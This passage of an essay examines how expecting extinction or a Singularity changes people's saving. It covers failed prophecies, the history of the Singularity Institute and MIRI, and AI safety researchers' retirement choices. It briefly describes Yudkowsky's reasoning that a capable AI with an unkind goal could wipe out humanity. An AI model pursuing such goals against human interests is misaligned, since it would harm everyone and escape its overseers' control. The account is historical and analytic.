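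Most of the Malawian evidence therefore concerns people who gained years of expected life, whereas a believer who fears extinction loses them. Losing years may not have exactly the opposite effects of gaining them. A person who expects to live longer has to find money to save. One who expects to die sooner can stop saving or spend what she has, but she can't undo an education she has already finished.

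### Fear of nuclear war

A person with a fatal gene may still save for her children. Extinction would kill the children too, so someone who expects it doesn't have that reason to save. The nearest historical parallel is the Cold War, when many people thought a nuclear war might kill them and everyone they knew.

The economist Joel Slemrod's 1986 paper, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, found that Americans tended to save less when the Doomsday Clock stood closer to midnight. Slemrod measured how great the danger seemed by using the clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe.

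The Doomsday Clock is a poor measure of public fear. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when many Americans were terrified. It also moved only eleven times between 1947 and 1984, so there were few changes to compare with saving. The clock did move towards midnight in the early 1980s, shortly before Americans began to save less, but credit was becoming easier to get and share prices were rising in those years. Either could have reduced saving without any fear of nuclear war.

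In 1990 Slemrod compared countries instead, and found that saving rates were lower where more people told pollsters they expected a world war. The polls at least measured what the public believed, but rich countries also differ in pensions, age structure, taxes and growth, and there are too few of them to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of fear.

Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett then studied individuals in a 1993 paper, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, using a survey of Americans around the end of the Cold War. People who thought nuclear war had become less likely were also more likely to report saving more. Comparing people within one country removes many of the differences between nations, but it leaves differences in temperament. A cheerful person may be more hopeful about world peace, her job and the point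 of saving, without any of these causing the others. The survey also relied on people's own reports of their saving, which they often remember badly.

All three studies point in the direction theory predicts for extinction. Chow and colleagues wanted such evidence for their own argument, but they judged that the available studies of disasters had severe limitations. One of their objections is that a nuclear war would leave survivors. A person who expects to be among them has a reason to save more, at least in forms that would survive the war, such as food or farmland. They also mention a study of the missile crisis in which shares did worse if the company had its headquarters in a city the Soviet Union was more likely to attack. Investors seem to have taken the threat seriously, but they were judging which companies might be destroyed, which wouldn't matter if everyone were going to die.

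### Five dollars now or five hundred later

Harold Camping, who ran the Christian broadcaster Family Radio, announced that Judgment Day would fall on May 21, 2011. He said God would take the saved to heaven that day and the world would end in October. Family Radio advertised the date on billboards across the United States.

A follower who talks confidently about such a date may still have private doubts. To test for this, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of faith*, offered Camping's followers a choice shortly before May 21 between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. The later payment would arrive after the date, when a sincere follower expected to have no use for it. They made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but did not accept Camping's date.

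The Adventists were generally willing to wait for a moderately larger payment. Almost all of Camping's followers took the $5, even when they could have had $500 by waiting. Someone who cared only about the money and saw a 2% chance of being around to spend it should have waited, because the expected value of the $500 would have been $10. The followers' choices suggest that they put that chance below 1%. Augenblick and colleagues concluded that their beliefs were sincere, extreme and unaffected by the size of the prize.

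The choice is better evidence of belief than any survey answer, but it may also have measured loyalty. Someone who accepts money payable in June admits to herself and to the researcher that the world may still exist then. A devout person might give up $495 to avoid that admission, even if she has doubts. The sample was also small, and followers who had begun to doubt Camping were probably less likely to attend his group's meetings.

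Some followers gave up far more than $495. NPR reported in May 2011 on a young couple who had left their jobs in New York to spend the remaining time with their small daughter. They had budgeted to have nothing left on May 21. The wife had given up the idea of medical school, and she was expecting a second child in June. Reporters looked for people like them, so we can't infer from the story how many followers did the same. But the couple did change their work, savings and education plans together, as economic theory predicts for people who are certain of the date.

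### Did the Millerites sell everything?

The Adventists in the experiment belong to a church that grew out of the movement around William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State. His followers came to expect Christ's return on October 22, 1844. In the popular version of the story, they sold or gave away all they owned, put on white robes and waited on hilltops.

The Millerites' robes are probably a legend. In *The Midnight Cry* (1944), Francis D. Nichol searched contemporary newspapers, letters and memoirs and found no reliable witness to them. Nichol was an Adventist editor who set out to defend the Millerites and had a motive to play down their excesses. But academic historians without that motive, including contributors to *The Disappointed* (1987), edited by Ronald Numbers and Jonathan Butler, have also doubted many of the wilder stories.

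The stories that Millerites sold their possessions have more basis in fact. Some farmers left crops in the field, some shopkeepers closed their shops, and some followers sold property to pay for the movement's newspapers or to help poorer members. Others kept working until the last days or even after them. Nobody counted how many did each, so the evidence doesn't show that Millerites in general sold everything. Most also had little time to arrange a sale, because Miller had first expected Christ's return by the spring of 1844 and the October date became popular only in late summer.

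Many of those who did part with money had reasons that economists would not predict. Millerites were more likely to settle their debts than to borrow, because they expected God to judge them and wanted to have wronged nobody. Someone who only expected money to become useless in October should have borrowed as much as possible in September. A sale could also prove a person's faith to neighbours who mocked it. Their behavior therefore reflects what they thought God wanted as well as how long they thought the world would last.

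The surviving stories are also biased towards those that ended well for the believer, because nobody had much reason to repeat the story of a farmer who left his potatoes in the ground and lost them. Adventists still tell of Leonard Hastings, a New Hampshire farmer who refused to dig his potatoes that autumn. According to the story, his neighbours' potatoes rotted in storage while his kept in the ground, and he sold them at a good price.

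### After the date has passed

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the best-known account of a failed prophecy. They studied a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. The researchers and their assistants joined the group under false pretences and watched what happened when neither the flood nor the saucers came.

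Their explanation became part of the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding contradictory beliefs. A person who has left a job for a prophecy finds it painful to admit that the prophecy was false. If her companions share the belief, she can reduce the discomfort by finding an excuse for the failure and persuading more people to join. In the book's account, Martin's followers avoided publicity before the date and sought it eagerly afterwards.

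Thomas Kelly disputed this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using newly opened archival papers. He found that the group had tried to win converts well before the date. Afterwards Martin took back the prediction, the group soon broke up and recruiting stopped. Kelly also found that the researchers had interfered with the group. They had invented psychic messages, and Riecken had acted as a spiritual authority within the group and later admitted helping to bring about its climax. Kelly concluded that the authors knew their central claims were false.

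If Kelly is right, the book should no longer count as evidence that believers become more committed when a date fails. Even so, some people keep their wider beliefs after a failed date. Martin went on delivering messages from other worlds for decades. Miller admitted his mistake about the date but still expected Christ to return soon. Camping first said that an invisible, spiritual judgment had taken place on May 21, then waited for the world to end in October, and in 2012 admitted that he had been wrong to predict dates.

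*Prophecy Fails Again* (1962), a study of a different group by Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden, had already given reason for doubt. More than a hundred members of an American church spent 42 days in underground shelters in the summer of 1960 because they expected a nuclear attack. When they came out, they kept their faith and decided God had been testing them, but did not start looking for converts. Their leaders had lost little by being wrong about the timing, since the shelters would still be useful if war came later.

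### A forecast without a date

AI forecasters rarely give a specific date as Camping did, and no single day can disprove a range of years with probabilities. If nothing dramatic happens by the end of 2027, a forecaster who gave that outcome a 50% chance has not clearly made a mistake. This makes it easier to change one's mind gradually, but also easier to avoid changing it at all. Scholars have compared expectations of a Singularity with religious prophecy partly for this reason, but one can't tell from a moving date alone whether a forecaster is learning or making excuses.

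The missing date also makes the belief much harder to act on. Suppose a woman has $60,000 and no other income. If she is certain that the world will end in five years, she can spend $12,000 a year. If she is just as certain that it will end, but thinks this could happen at any time in the next forty years, she can spend only $1,500 a year if she wants to be sure her money lasts. The couple who budgeted for May 21 could plan to have nothing left because they thought they knew the day, but few believers in a Singularity claim to know even the decade.

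Certainty matters as well. In the studies, people who knew they carried a fatal gene changed their plans the most, while people with a 50% risk of having it mostly lived as if they were healthy. Believers in a Singularity are usually more like the second group, because they have no test to take and can find well-informed people who will tell them the danger is small.

Unlike a disease gene or a flood, a Singularity might also make people rich. This possibility matters more for decisions about safety than for decisions about saving. Camping's followers also expected paradise, but they expected to reach it through salvation, so wearing a seat belt made no difference. Someone who expects a Singularity to bring abundance has to live until it happens, so she has more reason than most people to wear a seat belt.

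Huntington's disease is the closest parallel to the lost-wages scenario. Many carriers have to stop working years before they die and need money for care during those years. A carrier may therefore leave college early and still have good reason to save more than her healthy sister.

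## The Singularity movement before 2013

The movement that formed around the Singularity grew out of the Extropians, futurists who gathered around the philosopher Max More in Southern California in the late 1980s. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, wrote that they hoped nanotechnology, which would build machines from individual molecules, would let people live indefinitely or copy their minds into machines. The Extropians wanted markets to replace the state, and they blamed regulation for slow progress in medicine. Hughes was their rival within the wider transhumanist movement, which hopes to overcome human limits through technology. He belonged to its left wing and complained that libertarians and Singularitarians had pushed the left out of the movement's main association in 2009.

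The Singularitarians treated the Singularity as a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky was 19 when he started their mailing list in March 1999, and he published a plan for reaching it on 1 January 2000.

### How the Singularity Institute changed its aim

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed to build a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human that would start an intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. He wrote, "I intend to spend my life making it real." His target date was 2010, though he preferred 2005. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a superhuman intelligence could prevent this if it came first. He wrote that supporters should be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the rules if they passed.

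Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that July. When Natasha Vita-More asked on the Extropians' mailing list whether the institute meant to do research or "exercise a belief system", Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence."

Safety was part of the Institute's purpose from the beginning, at least on paper. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on the wiki Timelines, collects the purposes that the Institute gave on its American tax forms:

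| Years | Stated purpose, in short |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a "Friendly", self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, stable, self-modifying AI and build a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chance of surviving new technology |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build it "as necessary" |

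The Institute gradually shifted its emphasis from building the AI toward making sure it would be safe. In 2001 it was still doing both. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) discussed how to design a benevolent machine, and a month later the Institute began work on Flare, a programming language meant to help build one. It cancelled Flare in 2003.

By then Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the danger. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalled that in 2001 he had regarded friendliness as something to add "just to be sure". His view changed after 2002, when he was writing a science-fiction story about a device that forces a chosen outcome to happen without thinking. He saw that the device, natural selection and human intelligence all steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities. A machine could do the same if it had an accurate model of which actions lead to which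 results and a rule for ranking those results. Nothing about the model would make the rule a kind one, so a very intelligent machine could pursue any goal, including one that left no room for people.

Yudkowsky then reconsidered a design he had produced in 1997 and concluded that it would "pointlessly wipe out the human species" by turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He wrote this account about six years later and warned that he was unsure of the order of events, but the tax forms show a similar change at the Institute.

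Some made-up numbers show how a new view of the risk could reverse the Institute's priorities. Suppose each year without a superintelligence carries a 2% risk of a nanotechnology disaster, and programmers can either finish an AI in ten years or take twenty and be more careful. If every superintelligence is benevolent, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving under the fast plan and 67% under the slow one. Now suppose a hurried AI has only a 10% chance of being safe, and a careful one has 50%. The chance of survival falls to 8% under the fast plan and 33% under the slow one, so the slow plan is now better, even though the forecast of what AI can do is the same.

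The calculation assumes that nobody else builds a superintelligence during the extra ten years. Critics raised two opposing objections to the Institute's position on this. In Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, from the time of the first Summit in 2006, someone asked why people who feared a disaster spent so much energy bringing it closer. The reply was that the Institute wanted work that made Friendly AI more likely. The computer scientist Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, made the opposite objection in the comments on an essay by Yudkowsky (2008), *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. The essay described Yudkowsky's realisation that he had to stop and admit he did not yet know how to build such a machine. Legg answered that a small group attempting a harder version of the problem would probably not finish first, and so would probably not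 affect the future. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could see what the problem required while watching their rivals and the clock.

Outsiders soon saw the Institute mainly as a safety organisation. In its 2010 post *Singularity Summit*, the charity evaluator GiveWell described the Institute's mission as lowering the risks of creating AI. In its 2011 strategic plan, the Singularity Institute said that it existed to ensure that advanced machine intelligence benefited society. In January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and then moved from public outreach towards mathematical research on Friendly AI.

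Yudkowsky went further in 2025, when he and Nate Soares, who had led MIRI since 2015, published a book arguing against building superintelligence. On its companion website, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* answers the objection that people whom a superintelligence could cure will die during a delay. It argues that a superintelligence would kill those same people, so they have a better chance if humanity backs off from building one. In 2000 Yudkowsky had been prepared to evade regulation to build a superintelligence. In both years he expected machines to become far more intelligent than people, so that expectation alone would not have shown which policy he supported.

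### What the members did

At the 2008 Summit in San Jose, James Miller predicted that belief in a Singularity would lead people to sign up for cryonics. Nearly a dozen of the about 350 attendees, or about one in thirty, said they had signed up. Miller put the worldwide total at about 1,300, or about one person in five million.

Self-selection could explain much of this difference. Cryonics began in the 1960s, long before the Singularity movement, and anyone hoping for revival by future medicine had an obvious reason to attend a conference about future technology. People who enjoy unusual ideas and can afford a trip to California may also be more likely to both sign up for cryonics and attend the conference. Miller's belief came before his decision, but someone would have had to ask the other members which came first to find out whether the belief led to theirs.

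Most of the audience had not signed up for cryonics, but this doesn't show that they were insincere. Some were presumably journalists or sceptics, and others may have doubted that revival would ever work. Young believers also had less need of cryonics than old ones. Someone who was 25 in 2008 and expected the Singularity by 2030 had only a few per cent chance of dying before it came, and cryonics would help her only if she did.

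Members also gave money. According to Timelines, Peter Thiel matched donations to the Institute up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06, and the investor Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered up to $125,000 five years later. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) lists the backers of another matching fund, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Emil Gilliam, who had earlier told Yudkowsky that his AI designs were too much like human minds. The donations show that these people supported the cause, but not whether they changed their other plans, since a rich investor can give $10,000 without changing his plans for retirement.

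The Institute's employees apparently gave up more. Fox, an IBM software manager and Institute research associate, wrote in 2011 that they had no retirement savings plan and "put their money where their mouth is". This is weak evidence that they had stopped saving. Employees without a pension scheme may save on their own, and many small American employers offer no scheme. The Institute was also short of money and not always well run. In 2009 two former employees stole about $119,000 from it, almost as much as the matching fund that backers offered in the summer of 2011. Fox knew the staff and may have known that they had discussed pensions and decided against them, but he didn't say so.

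Yudkowsky's education raises a similar problem. He never attended college and began working on AI as a teenager, much as Miller would have predicted for someone who expected a Singularity before they could benefit from long training. But in his interview with Scientific American, he gave an ordinary economic reason to be unimpressed by college. He thought it mostly helped graduates get ahead of other people, so more student loans had only raised prices and debts.

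### Kurzweil's two bets

Ray Kurzweil, the best-known believer of the period, tried to live until the Singularity and to make money before it. By his own account, he took more than a hundred supplement pills a day, and he joined the cryonics organisation Alcor in case the pills failed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he said at a festival in 2024 that diligent people would reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2029. Medical progress would then add a year to their remaining life for each year that passed, and later more than a year. He called dying before then "a setback", and said he would leave instructions for robots to sort through his belongings after the Singularity.

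For comparison, American life expectancy at birth rose by about two years between 2000 and 2019, or roughly 38 days per year. Life expectancy would have to rise almost ten times as fast to reach escape velocity. Kurzweil expects AI to cause that acceleration, so the trend doesn't refute his prediction, but it shows no sign that the acceleration had begun by 2019.

Economic reasoning predicts Kurzweil's caution, but he also had ordinary reasons to look after his health. His father died of heart disease at 58, and Kurzweil learned at 35 that he had diabetes. He published a book about avoiding heart disease in 1993, twelve years before *The Singularity Is Near*. He later co-owned a company that sold supplements. He might well have followed a similar routine without expecting a Singularity.

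He also ran a hedge fund called FatKat, which used algorithms to try to beat the market. Fox took this as a sign that Kurzweil did not think future abundance would make saving pointless. The fund suggests that he still wanted money, but short-term trades can make a profit whatever happens in 2045. A pension that he could not draw on for decades would have been better evidence of what he expected.

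### Why believers gave opposite investment advice

Fox reasoned that if believers in a Singularity understood the future better than other investors did, they should be able to beat the market. But he found that they reached opposite conclusions from one another, and he judged that "knowledge which leads to contradictory conclusions is worse than useless".

Fox considered what each of Yudkowsky's three schools of thought implies for retirement saving. He reasoned that someone who expects accelerating change should buy shares early, because growth will exceed other investors' expectations and capital will gain value as labour loses it. An index fund, which holds shares across the whole market, removes the need to guess which companies will succeed. But if growth makes everyone rich, nobody needs to save for retirement. Fox thought the other two schools gave no reason to care about a pension.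 These conclusions differ because the assumed outcomes differ, so the beliefs can still help a saver who can weigh those outcomes by their probability.

Longer lives complicate the advice further, because a person who lives for centuries needs much more money but also has more healthy years in which to earn it. Fox's most specific suggestion was to buy an annuity, a contract that pays a yearly income until death, "before the insurance companies figure out what's going on". Suppose $100,000 buys an income of $6,000 a year from the age of 65. A customer who dies at 85 collects $120,000, while one who lives to 165 collects $600,000. After fifty years of 3% inflation, though, a fixed $6,000 would buy only about what $1,370 buys at the start. The insurer would also go bankrupt if most of its customers stopped dying. The plan therefore works best for someone who lives far longer than everyone else,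 which isn't the situation Fox expected.

He also asked whether a purely selfish person might donate to AI research instead of saving. He argued that this could make sense if the Singularity would bring either great fulfilment or total destruction, a small laboratory could influence which one happened, and ordinary investments would become worthless. He called that combination "a very long shot" and noted that each person could leave the donating to others.

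This free-riding problem looks severe on a rough calculation. Suppose a $1,000 donation raises humanity's chance of survival by one in a hundred million. For a donor who values her own life at $10 million, that is worth ten cents. If she values seven billion other lives equally, it is worth about $700 million. An altruist who accepted these figures should give and a selfish person should keep the money, so a donation may be better evidence of someone's altruism than of her forecast. The one-in-a-hundred-million figure is a guess that nobody can check, and a donation to a careless project might lower the chance of survival. Fox ended by recommending a mix of ordinary investments, a spread of advanced technology companies, and donations to long-term research. The ordinary investments were partly a hedge in case the idea was "poppycock".

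Thiel had offered different advice at the 2007 Summit. As Fox recalled the talk, Thiel expected either the collapse of civilisation, which would make all investments worthless, or enormous growth, which would make some of them extremely valuable. He therefore recommended investments that would do well at both extremes, even if they did less well in between. He gave the example of insurance companies, which would make large profits in very good times and which governments would have to rescue in widespread disasters. If things got even worse, no investment would help.

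Thiel made a related argument in his essay *The Optimistic Thought Experiment* (Policy Review, early 2008). He argued that an investor can't collect a profit after civilisation collapses, so he should value his investments by what they would be worth if it survives. This is the rule of planning for the futures in which the plan matters, and it has the same limit. It can help an investor choose between investments, but not decide how much to invest.

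The insurance example fared badly within a year. In September 2008 the American government rescued the insurer AIG and took almost 80% of the company in return. AIG survived, as Thiel had said a big insurer would, but its shares lost more than 95% of their value that year. Civilisation had not collapsed, so shareholders still needed that money. Thiel's strategy neglected the outcomes between collapse and enormous growth, in which a person's savings matter most. At the 2009 Summit, Thiel himself worried that the Singularity might take too long to arrive.

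### The comparison with religion

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci (2010) compared the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In those writings, good people suffer in a corrupt world until God replaces it and gives them glorified bodies. In Kurzweil's and Moravec's books, people suffer because their bodies limit what they can learn and eventually die, until technology moves their minds into machines. Both also expect machines to recreate the dead. Geraci thought the ideas inherited from religious writings helped make the books popular, whether or not their predictions were accurate.

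Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compared Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, an American evangelical writer who suggested in 1970 that the biblical end times could arrive within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. Both men expected the universe itself to change in stages that people could know in advance, beginning within a generation. Lindsey left the outcome to God, while Kurzweil gave human inventors the decisive role until machines surpassed them. Cole-Turner observed that when predicted dates pass, believers may lose confidence in the details and revise them but keep the broader faith.

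Hughes criticized the Institute itself as the "messianic" form of the movement, a "semi-monastic" attempt to build a machine that would save humanity from other machines. He considered this magical thinking. He also thought most Singularitarians expected to be among the lucky people who would merge with superintelligence while others were left behind.

Most Singularitarians rejected these comparisons. Hughes quoted a reply from Wikipedia, presumably by one of them, which listed the differences: Singularitarians relied on evidence, considered the outcome uncertain, thought that it depended on human action, and promised no special privileges to insiders or revenge on unbelievers. When John Horgan asked Yudkowsky in Scientific American about the charge that the Singularity was an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach. He said that nobody could forecast facts "by psychoanalyzing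 people", since some people would be escapists whether or not an AI could improve itself, and that a person who wonders whether there is a goblin in the closet should go and look.

He was right that a belief's resemblance to religion doesn't make it false. But the believers' psychology still matters for predicting their behavior, and the two accounts of it are harder to tell apart than either side suggests. One would expect members awaiting salvation to preserve their bodies, seek converts, and give time and money to the cause, but one would expect most of the same things from people trying to influence a dangerous technology. Cryonics fits the hope of escaping death better than it fits a concern for humanity, but people can have that hope without being religious.

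A better test is how members reacted to bad news about their beliefs. Several years before his target date, Yudkowsky concluded that his own design would kill everyone, and he gave up the plan rather than postpone it. Someone who only wanted reassurance would have had little reason to do this. But religious movements also revise their doctrines, and Yudkowsky still believed that his small institute had a vital part to play. He is also only one person, and the main source for the story.

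Hughes asked why, if believers thought that computing research might end the world, so few had done more than "contribute a couple of dollars". He suggested that this was because they had little experience of guns and rarely lived near one another. He feared violent confrontations over technology, but the violence he reported came from the movement's opponents. In 2011 an anarchist group that had attacked scientists named the Institute among dozens of targets.

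Their restraint has less dramatic explanations. Many members thought a good outcome was likely, and most may have doubted that they could change the outcome. Violence would also have been wrong, and it would probably have discredited their cause. The Institute's staff registered a charity, ran conferences and filed tax returns, so they evidently expected ordinary institutions to remain useful for some time.

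### The forecasts and choices in 2026

Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2003 he still considered that range reasonable. As of late 2026, about four years of it remain, so critics who treated his forecast as absurd have not yet been proven right. Some current forecasters would put the event inside his range.

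The predictions in Yudkowsky's plan were less accurate. Nobody built a seed AI by 2010, and the nanotechnological war he hoped to prevent had not happened by 2020, though he had said nobody could count on reaching that year safely. He expected AI to need a great deal of brilliant programming, rather than "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", but the most capable systems of the 2020s came from fairly simple training methods applied on an enormous scale. He was right that helping programmers would be an early and profitable use of AI.

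Fox's ordinary investments did very well. American shares rose more than fivefold, before dividends, between November 2011, when he published his essay, and the end of 2025. An investor who had never heard of the Singularity could have bought the same index fund, so this doesn't show that Fox's views about it gave him an advantage. Someone who didn't save because they thought the end was near missed that rise. If an employee who was 30 in 2011 had instead invested $2,500 a year for fifteen years at a 10% annual return, she would have had about $80,000. At 45 she still has time to make up much of the difference, if she can find the money and her work still pays.

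The effects of members' work and donations are harder to judge. They helped make AI safety a field of research, but some of the people who discussed the danger went on to build advanced AI. Legg did so at DeepMind, in which Thiel was an early investor. Timelines records that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was on a 2011 phone call in which Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell discussed the Institute's work.

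## Retirement saving among AI safety researchers

The Singularity Institute's staff had no pension plan in 2011, and nobody established whether they had chosen to go without one. In November 2026, Business Insider reporters asked six people who work on the dangers of AI how likely they thought a catastrophe was and whether that estimate had changed how they saved. The Greek news site Imerazante and the Indian newspaper Mint published detailed accounts of the answers.

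### Six forecasts and six ways of saving

| Researcher | Estimate | Time span | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction, unless humanity changes course | Next hundred years | Pays in the maximum |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction | Several decades, with 5% in the next few years | Saves more than before, partly in AI infrastructure shares |
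| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction | Possibly within five years | Spends no time on retirement planning |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction | His lifetime, mostly in the next 2 to 20 years | Plans much as he otherwise would |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | Over 50% chance of extinction | Ten years | Pays in nothing |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | No figure for extinction; a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 is quite likely without precautions | Five years | Has changed nothing |

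The man with the highest estimate saves as much as his accounts allow, and the man with the lowest has increased his saving. Krueger and Soares, who do the least about retirement, gave estimates in between.

The estimates are hard to compare because they cover different periods, but they can be roughly converted by assuming that the danger is constant. If the risk of extinction is 50% in every decade, the chance of surviving a century is one in 1,024, so the risk over the century is 99.9%. Yampolskiy's figure and the lower end of Soares's therefore imply about the same danger per year, and about a one-in-four chance that humanity survives the next twenty years. Neither man said that the danger was constant, and Yampolskiy may expect most of it soon. But if these estimates alone determined how much people saved, the two men would be saving similar amounts.

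Yampolskiy explained that even a 99.9% chance of extinction leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and that if he survives he would prefer not to be poor. He sounds like the woman in the saving example who can't bear to fall below a minimum and keeps saving however sure she is that the money will be useless. He can also afford to contribute the maximum and avoids luxuries anyway, so he probably gives up little enjoyment by saving. He won't invest directly in the laboratories that build advanced AI, for moral reasons rather than because of a forecast of their profits.

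Gleave mainly fears for his income. He thinks superintelligent AI could eliminate many jobs, so he is building up savings while he still has a salary. About half of Gleave's portfolio is in diversified global share indices, according to Imerazante. He also holds shares in the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Nebius, the memory-chip makers Micron and SK Hynix, and a fund of semiconductor companies. He said that if AI matters less than he expects, he will lose money on these shares but will have many working years to earn it back.

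This is a sensible hedge, because the shares should do well in futures where his wages disappear. But much of the money for AI safety comes from people who became rich through AI, so a collapse in AI shares could also reduce donations to organisations like his. He would then lose part of his savings and perhaps his job, and have to rely on finding ordinary work in software.

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, still plans for retirement because he may live to see it and because planning gives him and his family security. The saving example leaves out the second reason. If savings give a family peace of mind this year, they are worth something even if extinction follows, so a believer should hold more of them than the formula suggests. Mowshowitz has also invested based on his view of AI and says the investments have paid off, but he did not say what they were.

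Krueger's answer is harder to interpret. He told Business Insider that he spends no time planning for retirement, but he could still have retirement savings, because an employer can pay into a default pension for years while the employee ignores the subject. He says that he has devoted his life to reducing the danger and has turned down very large sums from technology companies, and he has also decided not to have children. Kirsch, who invests conservatively, understands why some colleagues stop saving but wouldn't recommend it, because the future is very uncertain and people can still influence it.

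Four of the six are still saving. Business Insider did not pick the six at random. Soares had made news with his pension a month earlier, and several of the others lead organisations that campaign about the danger or research it. Even in a random sample, two out of six having stopped would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 4% to 78% of the field. Both accounts repeat Business Insider's warning that the six may not represent other AI researchers. The Swedish site Dagens PS nevertheless put Soares in its headline, *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* ("The AI expert doesn't save for his pension"), and mentioned Yampolskiy and Gleave, who do save, further down.

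### Soares's old Google account

Soares made his remark in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, published on 21 October 2026. "I do not save for retirement right now," he said, adding that he had a 401(k), an American employer-sponsored retirement account, from his time at Google but had not contributed for a decade. IBTimes UK's headline, *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*, makes this sound like a recent decision. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* attributes the whole decade without contributions to his doubts about humanity's future.

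Contributions to a 401(k) come out of the worker's pay, so someone who leaves a company normally can't keep adding to its plan. Soares's contributions to his Google account would have ended when he left the technology industry in 2014, whatever his reason for leaving. He could have opened an individual retirement account, which doesn't depend on an employer, or joined a plan at MIRI if it offered one. The job change doesn't explain why he did neither, but his beliefs are only one possible reason.

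In *What does it do to your daily life*, on their book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky confirm that they put no money into 401(k)s, but say the question "isn't very informative". They write that Soares took a third of his previous salary to work on AI risk. They also say that their investments and other factors outside MIRI have done well enough that they would be financially fine if they retired tomorrow, even if the world lasted into their old age.

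They are right that a man who already has enough for his old age has little reason to save more, whatever he expects from AI. For an economist, what he does with his existing wealth matters more. Someone who was sure of extinction within ten years would be spending it, but the two still have investments that they expect could support them for decades. Those investments are in effect retirement savings, even though they aren't in a 401(k).

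Soares's beliefs probably played some part. In 2025 he told The Atlantic that he had stopped saving because "I just don't expect the world to be around." But the pay cut is much better evidence of what he believes. On a salary of $150,000, for example, a two-thirds cut would be $100,000 a year, several times the $17,500 that most employees could put into a 401(k) in 2014.

Critics sometimes ask why people like Soares don't borrow enormous sums that they expect never to repay. Soares and Yudkowsky answer that no bank would make such a loan if they were honest about their plan, and that they won't lie to get one. The LessWrong post *You can’t really bet on doom* notes that an empty pension is also weak evidence that someone expects doom, because some people care much more about the present than the future anyway.

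### Hendrycks's cash and the Korineks' holiday

Soares's 2025 remark spread together with one by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Tangermann based a headline about experts in general, *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, on these two men. He wrote that Hendrycks, too, expected humanity to be gone by his retirement. Hendrycks was less definite when he told The Atlantic that he expected everything to be automated by then, if people were still around. A fully automated world could just as well be the abundance scenario or the lost-wages scenario.

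Hendrycks had given a different reason two years earlier. In Marketplace's 2023 report *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*, he said he wasn't putting money into his 401(k) because he thought the long-term risk of catastrophe was substantial and wanted his money to be "more liquid". He was in his late twenties and was thinking of disasters, such as a war fought with AI, in which he might need cash quickly. Someone with that worry may save as much as other people but keep the money in a different account. Marketplace doesn't report how much Hendrycks saved elsewhere, so it's unclear whether he was saving less.

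The same radio report described a family who did spend more. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife, Sharon, used to do financial work for private companies. She described herself as frugal, but said they had decided to take an extra, very expensive holiday that year. They could afford it partly because they weren't saving for college, which they thought their children, then aged 8 and 6, would never attend. Sharon had not returned to an office job because she no longer saw the point.

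The Korineks behaved as consumption smoothing predicts for people who expect to be rich or have fewer bills later. Anton understands the theory better than almost anyone, so they may have used it to decide on the holiday. But the decision doesn't show that they had given up on saving in general, because they rejected a 529 plan, an American account that is tax-free only if the family spends the money on education. If the child doesn't study, the family pays income tax and a 10% penalty on the growth. Since 2024, the family has been able to move up to $35,000 into the child's retirement account if the plan is at least 15 years old. A family that doubts its children will go to college still has a good reason to put the money in an ordinary account instead.

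A mistake could also do more harm to a family with less money. If the elder child does want to start college in 2033, an economics professor's family can probably pay from income, other savings or loans. A poorer family that made the same choice might leave the child with large debts.

Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left the company. He wrote that he couldn't think about "how much to save for retirement" without wondering whether humanity would make it that far. In the post, which Fortune (2025) quoted, he didn't mention any change in what he saved.

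### What the rules of retirement accounts change

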